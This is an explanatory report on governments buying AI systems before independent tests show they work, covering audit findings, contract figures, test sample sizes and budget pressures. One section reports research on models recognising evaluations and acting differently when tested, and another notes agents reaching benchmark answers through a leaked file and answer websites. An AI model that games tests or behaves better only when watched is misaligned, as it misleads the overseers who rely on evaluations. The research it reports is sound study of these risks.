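# Government procurement of AI systems ahead of demonstrated reliability

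## What does it mean to buy an AI system before it is shown to work?

Government procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies from outside companies. These purchases now include artificial intelligence software that sorts benefit claims, compares faces at airports, picks out possible targets in satellite images or drafts text for office staff. Some of these systems are supported by good evidence when governments buy them, but others have a contract, a budget and a roll-out date before anyone independent of the seller has measured how often they are right.

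In this report, demonstrated reliability means a stated rate of correct performance under stated conditions, supported by enough independent trials. For example, a system might have classified storm damage correctly for 93 of every 100 houses, in photographs of towns its developers had never used, with the results counted by someone else. That could qualify if the test included enough houses. The claim that a system "identifies storm damage from aerial photographs" does not qualify, because it gives no rate, test conditions or number of trials. Early commitment means a promise, order or strong expectation of purchase that comes before independent evidence that the system works in use. The vendor is the company that sells the system. The programme office is the government team that runs the purchase and is responsible for its cost and schedule.

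### From need to use

A purchase starts, at least on paper, with a need. The legislature approves the money. The programme office turns the need into requirements and publishes a solicitation, which invites vendors to make offers. Officials compare the offers, negotiate a price and award a contract. The vendor then develops the system or adapts one it already sells.

Testing is either developmental or operational. Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its technical specification, and the vendor often does much of it. Operational testing checks whether the system does its job when ordinary users work with it in realistic conditions. A test counts as independent only if someone other than the vendor and the programme office runs it or at least controls it. If the results satisfy the buyer, the next step is acceptance, the buyer's formal statement that the delivery meets the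 contract. Production (for hardware) or roll-out (for software) follows, and then use.

Auditors mostly review AI purchases after they are made. In the United States, the main auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress and provides much of what legislators know about how purchases went. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 AI purchases at four agencies, several of which did not follow the textbook order. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that included a chatbot the vendor had added, though GSA had never stated a requirement for one. Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted the capability quickly. Its officials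 later found that they could not hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables. Without written requirements, testers also have no standard for judging whether a system does what it should.

What makes a purchase early is the position of the commitment relative to the independent evidence.

| Order of events | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | Solicitation | Trial or prototype | Independent test in realistic conditions | Commitment to buy | Roll-out and use |
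| Early commitment | Solicitation | Commitment to buy | Development and the vendor's own tests | Roll-out and use | Independent test, if any |

A vendor's demonstration before the contract is signed, however impressive, does not stop a purchase from counting as an early commitment in the sense used here. But a contract that pays only for a trial is not an early commitment. Maven officials told GAO that they gave several AI vendors fairly small contracts to try their products before committing to larger ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, after deciding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost.

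### Degrees of commitment

Buying an AI system can mean very different things. The smallest commitment is a trial at little or no charge. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for $1 per agency. A year later OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced a successor deal that was also open to state, local and tribal governments. It waived the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halved usage charges. An agency that accepts such an offer can later drop the system having spent almost nothing.

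A prototype agreement is a US "other transaction" agreement to build and try a prototype, largely outside the ordinary procurement rules. It can lead to a larger order without a new competition. Press coverage of these agreements usually leads with the ceiling, the most the government could pay under the agreement. The obligation is the amount the government has legally committed to pay so far. GAO's legal decision *B-300480.2* defines an obligation as "a definite commitment that creates a legal liability of the government" to pay, with payment typically following later.

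The gap between the two can be very large. The awards below all come from the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which lists a single day's announcements.

| Vendor and work | Most it could pay | Obligated at award | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borsight, avionics for training aircraft | $2,180,000,000 | $8,774,306 | 0.4% |
| American Electronic Warfare Associates, aircraft research and test support | $466,653,786 | $0 | 0% |
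| OpenAI, prototype "frontier AI" | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | 1.0% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, wireless networks for ships, under the rule for follow-ons to prototypes | $96,076,412 | $30,351,258 | 31.6% |

The OpenAI award was one of four agreements with $200 million ceilings that the Pentagon signed with leading AI companies in the summer of 2025. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the procurement record, still showed about $2.0 million obligated at the end of March 2026, with the end date pushed back a year to June 2027. Such copies can lag behind the official books, so the figure may be out of date, but it gives no sign of a $200 million purchase. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had contrasted the award's one-year timetable with the Pentagon's many large IT contracts that guarantee only a small part of the headline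 sum and leave the rest to options the department may never exercise. The low obligations and the later end date weaken that contrast.

Two larger deals have the same structure. In July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) combined 75 contracts with the data-analysis company Palantir into a single agreement lasting up to ten years, with a cap of $10 billion. In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) did something similar for the defence technology company Anduril, with a maximum of $20 billion over a five-year base period and a five-year option. The Army said both figures were maximum potential values, not obligations. According to DefenseScoop, the Palantir deal does include a firm order, meaning a quantity the buyer must take and pay for. The Army must spend a minimum amount and can decide how much more to buy. The cap does not determine whether either deal is early in the sense above. The Army called Palantir's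 software proven, and if independent tests confirm that for a given product and use, an order for it is not early.

A political announcement does not oblige anyone to pay, but it can still create the "strong expectation of purchase" in the definition. When the Pentagon announced the OpenAI award, an official described it as a step toward "accelerating the adoption of advanced AI" and promised partnerships with other companies within weeks. Although under $2 million had been obligated, OpenAI was already preparing for much larger government sales and used the announcement to launch a government initiative. The $200 million award equalled about 2% of the annual revenue the company claimed, and Breaking Defense took the launch as a sign that OpenAI expected further contracts.

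A buyer's heaviest commitment to an AI system may come without a new contract, because the system can become so embedded in daily work that it is hard to leave whatever the existing contract allows. The Pentagon faced this problem in 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted contract terms against the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute in which the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the military had six months to phase out a model already widely embedded in its platforms. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force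 Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that recertifying the altered systems could take months and that some users were stalling.

Six months on, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of classified work had been moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He also called relying on a single model a mistake. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story republished by Prensa Libre, reported that the department had stopped using the company's tools. The dispute was over terms of use, not faults, so it is evidence only of how hard it is to leave a vendor. A determined buyer left in about seven months, but an agency that discovered a serious fault in an embedded model would face the same retraining and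 recertification, probably with less political will.

### What changes when the purchase is AI

When an army tests a truck and then buys it, the trucks that arrive closely match the one it tested. An AI system often differs from the version the buyer tested, because the buyer is often getting a service rather than a product. The vendor runs the model and continues to supply its outputs, usually under a licence. Most of the 44 contracts and agreements in GAO's sample, which was not meant to be representative, were for services. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample said that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm did.

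A vendor that runs the model can also change it after the sale. The new version may well be better, but it is not the system the buyer tested, so the earlier results may not apply. GSA has faced this problem on USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. Its staff repeatedly run the same performance tests on the models, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

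Behaviour also varies with input, in ways that are hard to predict from a specification. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. FEMA officials found that the model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected more errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. Even identical inputs can produce different outputs, because generative models commonly choose words partly at random. One IT contractor complained to Air Force Times that Grok, a model from xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The complaint is anecdotal, but it illustrates why one good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

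A model's performance can also fall as the data it receives move away from the data its developers built it on, a problem called model drift. For example, claim forms change, fraudsters change their methods, or a town rebuilds with different roofs. GAO bases the need for continuing assessment partly on the definition of AI in federal law, under which such systems learn from experience as they receive new data. Many commercial models do not learn this way between releases because the vendor freezes them, but a frozen model can still drift. Evidence that an AI system is reliable therefore applies to a particular version at a particular time, and a purchase that began in the upper row of the timeline can end up in something like the lower one if nobody tests the system again.

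### How common it is

Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to the government's chief information officer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a slightly smaller rise at 11 agencies, from 571 reported uses to 1,110. The government-wide inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses, but sources differ on the 2024 total. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,757, which makes the growth 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133, which makes it 69%, and attributes part of the rise to wider reporting.

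These figures count uses of AI and don't show how many systems were bought, or bought before they were shown to work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were pilots or not yet deployed, so many may be the kind of trial a careful buyer should run. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies explained who did the development, but most entries in the inventory lacked that information.

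Agencies have to report on matters such as testing before deployment, monitoring and routes of appeal for high-impact AI, the government's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. Some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems. An agency may have run a test and left the entry blank, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a system was tested. The Department of Defense, which signed the largest agreements described above, does not have to publish an inventory at all. Government buying of AI is common and growing, and public evidence of reliability is often incomplete, but nobody can work out from these figures how many systems were bought before they were shown to work.

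### The claim about hidden faults

Early commitment might waste money on systems that do not work. A more specific objection is that it makes vendors hide faults, because a vendor that has or expects a large order has something to lose if a fault comes out.

That could be true, but it could also be false, since a vendor with a secure order may have less to fear from admitting a fault than one still competing for the work. Or it could be true only in some cases, such as when payment depends on meeting a date and no outsider tests the system.

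A fault can also go unreported without the vendor hiding it. The vendor may not know of it, or the buyer may know and fail to pass it on. FEMA's officials told their vendor about the problems with the damage model but did not document them. GAO found that the agency then kept the vendor for another 12 months, before retiring the system by February 2026. GAO was concerned that other FEMA staff using the same contract might never learn of the problems. It did not accuse the vendor of concealing anything.

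## How much testing would show that an AI system is reliable?

The standards body ASTM (2021) defines reliability as the probability that a product or system will work after a given time or amount of use, under specified conditions. For an AI system that handles one case at a time, that probability is its success rate. A test can support a minimum success rate at a stated level of confidence, such as "at least 99% correct, with 95% confidence", but it cannot reveal the true rate because it covers only a sample of cases.

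Suppose a benefits agency wants a tool that reads each new claim and sends it either straight to payment or to a caseworker for checks. The agency handles 200,000 claims a year and decides it can tolerate one wrongly sorted claim in 100, or 2,000 a year. It also has to decide what counts as an error. Sending a simple claim to a caseworker delays it by a few days, while paying an ineligible claim may leave the claimant with a debt. For now, suppose both count as errors.

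### Counting the trials

Call the required reliability R, here 0.99. If the tool's true success rate is exactly R and each trial is independent of the others, the chance that it gets n claims right in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For a worse tool the chance is smaller. The agency wants n to be large enough that a substandard tool would be unlikely to get through by luck. If it wants confidence C, it needs Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest suitable number of trials:

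n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

Jose (2023) describes the success run theorem as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing. Under the theorem, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence requires 299 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9% requires 2,995.

The rule of three estimates how many failure-free trials an agency needs to be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below p. The exact number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

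The 95% means that a tool below the standard would pass at most 5% of the time, not that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. A vendor that can keep retaking the test with fresh claims will therefore eventually pass, even with a bad tool.

A zero-failure test can also reject good tools. A tool that errs on only 1 claim in 1,000, ten times better than the agency requires, would fail a 299-claim test about 26% of the time. If the agency allows one error, it needs a longer test of 473 claims, but the same tool would pass about 92% of the time.

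| Tolerable error rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The agency has to choose its column before the test starts. If it plans to test 299 claims but would extend the test to 473 after seeing one error, a tool with an error rate of just over 1% has a nearly 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

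### What a 50-case demonstration can establish

Suppose the vendor sorts 50 claims in front of officials and gets every one right. By the formula, the agency can be 95% confident that the tool is right at least 94.2% of the time. The error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or 11,600 wrongly sorted claims a year. A tool that errs on 3% of claims, three times the agency's limit, would sort all 50 correctly about 22% of the time. If the tool gets 48 of the 50 right, the error rate could be as high as 12%.

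A 50-claim demonstration cannot show that a tool meets a 1% error limit, but it can give good grounds for rejecting one. A tool that gets one claim in ten wrong would have only about a 0.5% chance of a perfect score, so 50 claims are enough to weed out very poor tools. If a tool's true error rate were 1%, it would make three or more errors in 50 claims only about 1.4% of the time, so that result would count strongly against it.

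All this assumes that the 50 claims were a random sample. If the vendor chose them, the calculation does not apply.

### Tasks with many steps

The vendor might instead offer an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps and uses other software to do so. It might take 20 steps to look up the claimant's earnings, check the address, compare the dates and draft a letter. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or fail about once in 2,000 steps.

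Showing that even one step is reliable enough for the complete task to succeed 99% of the time would take nearly 6,000 failure-free trials. Testing the complete task takes far fewer, because 299 runs without a failure support the 99% figure however many steps each run contains.

The 82% figure is based on the assumption that steps fail independently and that no error is corrected later. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and sometimes one mistake leads to several more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, found that models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. The models it tested date from early 2025 or before, so this pattern is more useful now than the exact success rates.

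### Average accuracy and consistency

Two tools can each sort 90% of claims correctly but fail in different ways. Tool A gets the same 10% of claims wrong every time, so the agency can look for what those claims have in common and send similar ones to staff. Tool B has a 10% chance of error on any claim each time it runs, so two people with identical claims may get different answers, and the chance that five runs of the same claim are all correct is only 59%.

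One advantage of tool B is that the agency can run it three times on each claim and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate to 2.8% if the errors are independent from run to run. This doesn't help with tool A, because its errors fall on the same people every time. Repeated runs also can't replace new cases in a test. Running a tool like A six times on 50 claims gives 300 results, but they are no better as evidence than the original 50.

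The most thorough attempt to measure such differences comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

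The team ran the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The team ran every task five times, turning off random word choice where possible. They also reworded the instructions, deliberately made other software fail, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. From the results, they calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety.

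Accuracy rose steadily across two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most handled software faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded, which matters for an agency whose claimants all describe their circumstances differently. Models became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the GAIA benchmark they did not become better at predicting which tasks they would fail. For example, a tool that reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot help a caseworker decide which claims to check.

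These scores are not success rates. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, and an agent that was right 71% of the time scored 0.71, because an agent that fails every time scores as well on this measure as one that succeeds every time. The team designed it this way to separate reliability from capability, so an agency needs both the accuracy and reliability figures. The difference in scales also makes "only a little" hard to interpret, because a small rise on one may matter as much as a large rise on the other.

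A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that better models will solve the problem on their own. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. That was true of the models they tested, though stronger ones have appeared since. Their evidence is also narrow, coming from two benchmarks with one software set-up for each. One of these, τ-bench, supplied only 26 usable tasks. By the zero-failure rule, even a perfect result on 26 tasks could not rule out an error rate as high as about 11%.

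### Where the formula stops working

The formula needs a clear definition of failure, independent trials and a test sample that matches real use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that for AI agents, nobody has yet specified what counts as failure, what mix of demands an agent will face or what conditions it will work in. This problem is serious for a general assistant that may face any request on any website, but smaller for a claims tool with two possible outputs, whose owner has years of old claims to draw on. Even so, the count of 299 is a minimum.

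Test cases often resemble one another. If somebody makes 300 test claims by writing 50 and changing the names and dates in each, and the tool treats the variants alike, the agency in effect has 50 trials. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, addresses a related problem by modelling how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. According to Executive Gov, the paper's framework separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer needs the second figure, but vendors usually quote the first.

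Field data can differ from test data even when the test sample is large. For example, claims from last spring will not include people affected by a rule that changed in the autumn. The best available remedy is to test on a random sample of the agency's own recent claims, preferably one the vendor has never seen. The Princeton team found that their agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark through a file left in a shared directory, and that some agents went to websites that hosted the answers. The team has since blocked these routes.

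The answer key also needs checking. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. If the staff who label the agency's test claims are wrong 2% of the time, a perfect tool would appear to make about six errors in 299 claims and would almost certainly fail.

An overall error rate can hide frequent failures on a rare type of claim. Suppose 2% of claims come from people with two part-time jobs, and the tool gets a fifth of those wrong. That adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the tool could still meet the 1% limit. Showing 99% reliability for this group alone would take 299 of its claims, and a random sample would need about 15,000 claims to include that many. The agency can instead select such claims for testing and report the result separately.

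Some failures are so serious that no practical number of trials can show they are rare enough. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse how a system can fail and limit the damage when it does. A benefits agency could similarly limit damage by requiring a caseworker's approval before the tool refuses a claim. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare disaster.

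Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero when the vendor updates the model. The agency may reasonably give the old results some weight if the change was small, but the number of new trials it needs depends heavily on that weight, and usually only the vendor knows how much has changed. Repeating the whole test after each update is safer, and it is inexpensive once the agency has a labelled set of claims. Repeating the test still will not catch model drift, which is one reason NIST researchers wrote in March 2026 of a growing need to monitor systems in real-world settings.

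### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a truck, might perform better because it is being tested, since many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

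This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal workings of six models that are open to such inspection, and found that all six represented the difference between tests and ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had classed the exchange as a test. An agency therefore cannot rule out test recognition by reading what a model writes.

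Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave differently when they detect a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that they sometimes do. They may try to pass, or they may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Bharadwaj summarises work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on what models did. According to Heidari and colleagues, at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be trustworthy.

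Most of this research concerns safety, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and offers little reason to think that a model would sort benefit claims more carefully in a test than at work. The risk is greater for an agent with room to cut corners, for example by skipping an identity check when nobody seems to be watching. The agency can reduce the risk at little cost by running the tool on live claims alongside its staff, without acting on the output. The inputs are then real and contain few clues that a test is under way. Such clues can be trivial. In the Princeton study, some folder names included the benchmark's name.

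### The comparison with human staff

Agencies rarely ask for this sort of proof from the people they hire. A new caseworker gets the job after an interview, some training and perhaps a few months of supervision, without first having to make 299 decisions with no errors. Suppose the agency's staff sort 4% of claims wrongly and the tool would sort 2% wrongly. Rejecting the tool for failing the 1% standard would be hard to defend, because it would still spare 4,000 claimants a year from a mistake.

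This is a good objection to a fixed standard, but somebody has to measure the 4% it depends on. Impressions are a poor guide, because people's performance can vary surprisingly from task to task. In METR's study, skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer software tasks, but in 236 of 249 attempts at the short ones. Neither figure applies to caseworkers, so the agency would have to measure their error rate itself.

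For a fair comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions and tools. It also proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its aim of comparing AI with people in general. The agency should test its own caseworkers instead, since they are the alternative to the tool. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can build other AI agents, two people attempted each task under conditions close to the AI's, and neither side was consistently ahead. But the people could use an AI coding assistant, so the test compared AI alone with people using AI. That comparison is more useful to many agencies, because their caseworkers may soon have such help whether or not the agency buys the sorting tool.

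Comparing the tool with human staff may lower the standard it has to meet, but the test would still have to be large. The agency would need roughly 1,140 claims, each sorted by both the tool and its staff, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 2% at the usual significance level. It would also need someone else, such as a panel of senior caseworkers, to decide the right answers. If the agency used its staff's ordinary decisions as the answer key, the staff would score 100% by definition, and every mistake of theirs that the tool avoided would count against the tool.

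Equal error rates would not make the tool equivalent to a caseworker either, because a caseworker who misreads a rule affects only the claims they handle, while a tool that makes the same mistake applies it to all 200,000 claims. The vendor may, however, be able to correct the tool everywhere at once if someone notices and reports the mistake.

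## Why do governments commit early, and when is that reasonable?

Waiting for test results can do harm. If the benefits agency's tool would halve its caseworkers' 4% error rate, each month of testing leaves about 330 claimants with mistakes that the tool would have prevented. The agency wants a test because it doesn't yet know whether the tool is that accurate, but an official who argues for buying now isn't necessarily being careless.

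### The case for speed

The bluntest official argument for committing early is in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January 2026. In this memorandum, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders and senior officials that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk, so the comparison rests on his judgement. The Pentagon had few specialists to check it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

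In the memorandum, Hegseth called for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He gave the same status to only one other criterion, "model objectivity" (freedom from ideological tuning), and not to measured reliability. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. His list of "blockers" includes contracting, security approvals, and test and evaluation. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". The board cannot waive testing that Congress requires, but the department wrote many of its testing rules itself, and it had already cut its operational testing office in 2025.

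The argument for these orders is that waiting is risky, because if an enemy fields a useful AI system first, soldiers have to face it with whatever they already have. GAO has criticised badly planned weapons purchases for decades, yet its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) makes a similar point: every month of delay leaves troops relying on older and less capable equipment.

AI also goes out of date quickly, so a vendor may stop selling a model before a year-long test of it is finished. Officials on Project Linchpin, an Army programme that builds shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI. But fast change is also a reason not to commit. A senior GSA official warned against tying agencies to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s that Google displaced. Buyers in such a market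 should therefore want the newest product and a short contract.

Some faults appear only in use, because test designers can include only the situations they think of, and thousands of users will soon produce others. Hegseth wanted to put AI "in operators' hands" and gather feedback "within days not years". Early deployment works well for a tool that drafts letters, because the user can see a bad letter and rewrite it. It works less well when users cannot easily tell that an output is wrong, or when the first error does serious harm.

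The last argument is that companies will not invest without a buyer. Software that recognises submarines in sonar recordings has hardly any civilian customers, so a company may reasonably refuse to build it without a promise of a sale. The argument is weak for general-purpose models. Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford figures quoted by GAO, and Hegseth's strategy relies on that private money.

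Most of these arguments support using AI systems early, which does not require committing to them early. The Pentagon could give a new model to 500 people next week without promising to buy it for three million people. Hegseth's strategy allows this, since it also requires programme managers to insist on modular designs whose parts other companies can replace.

The White House has since put more emphasis on checks. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster while maintaining oversight of matters such as reliability and accountability, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a shift toward caution. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes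 national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasized speed.

### How slow ordinary purchases are

The complaint about delay is well founded. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) measured the time from a major programme's start to its initial operational capability, when some units have the system in a minimal usable form. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took an average of 132 months. Another 17 that had not reached it were expected to take an average of 149 months, or just over 12 years. GAO expects this average to rise because it leaves out six programmes that have yet to set new dates, mostly after long delays.

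These programmes buy ships, aircraft and missiles, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to buy a chatbot. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs gave GAO a more relevant estimate. They said a contract under the ordinary procurement rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals, and that agencies buying at that pace are no longer buying innovation.

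But neither figure shows that testing causes the delay. The two years at Veterans Affairs pass before anyone signs a contract, and the officials blamed market research and approvals. An agency could shorten both without cutting any tests. In the weapons programmes, GAO attributes delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes. Poor test results usually delay a programme because the system has a fault that needs fixing.

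Starting a programme before its technologies are mature can slow it down. The Pentagon has a fast-track route for programmes it intends to finish within five years. Of the 40 large programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, and GAO found that such programmes struggled to deliver anything usable on time. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. Its task was easier than most, partly because it built on proven technology.

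Haste sometimes leaves an agency unable to require tests of the system it buys. FEMA wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for natural disasters. Its officials told GAO that a new contract would have taken too long, so they used an existing one. Under that contract, they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

A department can be slow to deploy AI even when it is in a hurry. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its staff. It started with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a July date for ChatGPT. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both models arrived on 31 August, nearly nine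 months after the launch. By then they had the security approval needed to handle sensitive unclassified data, but that approval does not show that their answers are right.

### Budgets, politics and fear of missing out

Some early commitments have little to do with a system's merits. The best-documented cause is the year-end budget deadline. US agencies generally have to commit each year's discretionary money by 30 September or return it to the Treasury, so an official with money left in late September gives up almost nothing by spending it on a doubtful project.

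Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, looked for this effect in 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7% of spending, 4.9 times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast said he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, just after the fiscal year ended on the East Coast, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

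A year-end spending rush is not necessarily wasteful, since officials can plan for it, but Liebman and Mahoney found lower ratings for major IT projects that began in the last week of a fiscal year. They studied 686 projects with a total planned cost of $130 billion. Each project's rating, from 0 to 10, combined scores for cost and schedule with a judgement by the agency's chief information officer. Projects rated below 4 accounted for 48.7% of the money in last-week projects, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for last-week spending, depending on which other differences between projects they controlled for. A few large, low-rated projects account for much of the gap, but a smaller gap remains when each project counts equally.

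Differences in officials' competence don't seem to explain why late projects were rated lower. Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office and found a gap of similar size, though it was less precisely measured when they weighted projects by cost. Information officers' memories of the rush don't seem to explain the lower ratings either, because the gap was much the same among officers who had held their posts for three years or less, many of whom would not have been there to see it.

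A bigger problem is that the whole difference comes from the information officers' judgement, since cost and schedule scores were not significantly worse for late projects. Liebman and Mahoney reply that agencies can reset a missed milestone, which makes those two scores less informative. This seems fair. Their data also do not record whether anyone tested a system before the agency bought it. The study is good evidence that a spending deadline lowers the quality of what agencies buy, but only indirect evidence that it leads them to buy untested systems. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) kept both main findings in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

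The Department of Justice, which can carry unused IT money into the next year, had neither the surge in IT spending nor the fall in quality. It is only one agency with few contracts, but this suggests that changing budget rules could help.

GAO found that defence programmes have an incentive to award large contracts and commit money quickly so that they do not lose it to another programme. Spending the money then too often counts as success. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs, and most are now going into storage.

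Political announcements add another kind of pressure. The Pentagon's press release launching GenAI.mil, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth announces Google AI program to deliver on Trump's 'mandate'*, said that Trump had "instituted a mandate" for technological superiority in AI and that the department was "delivering on this mandate". An official who finds that such a system performs badly has to report bad news about a presidential priority.

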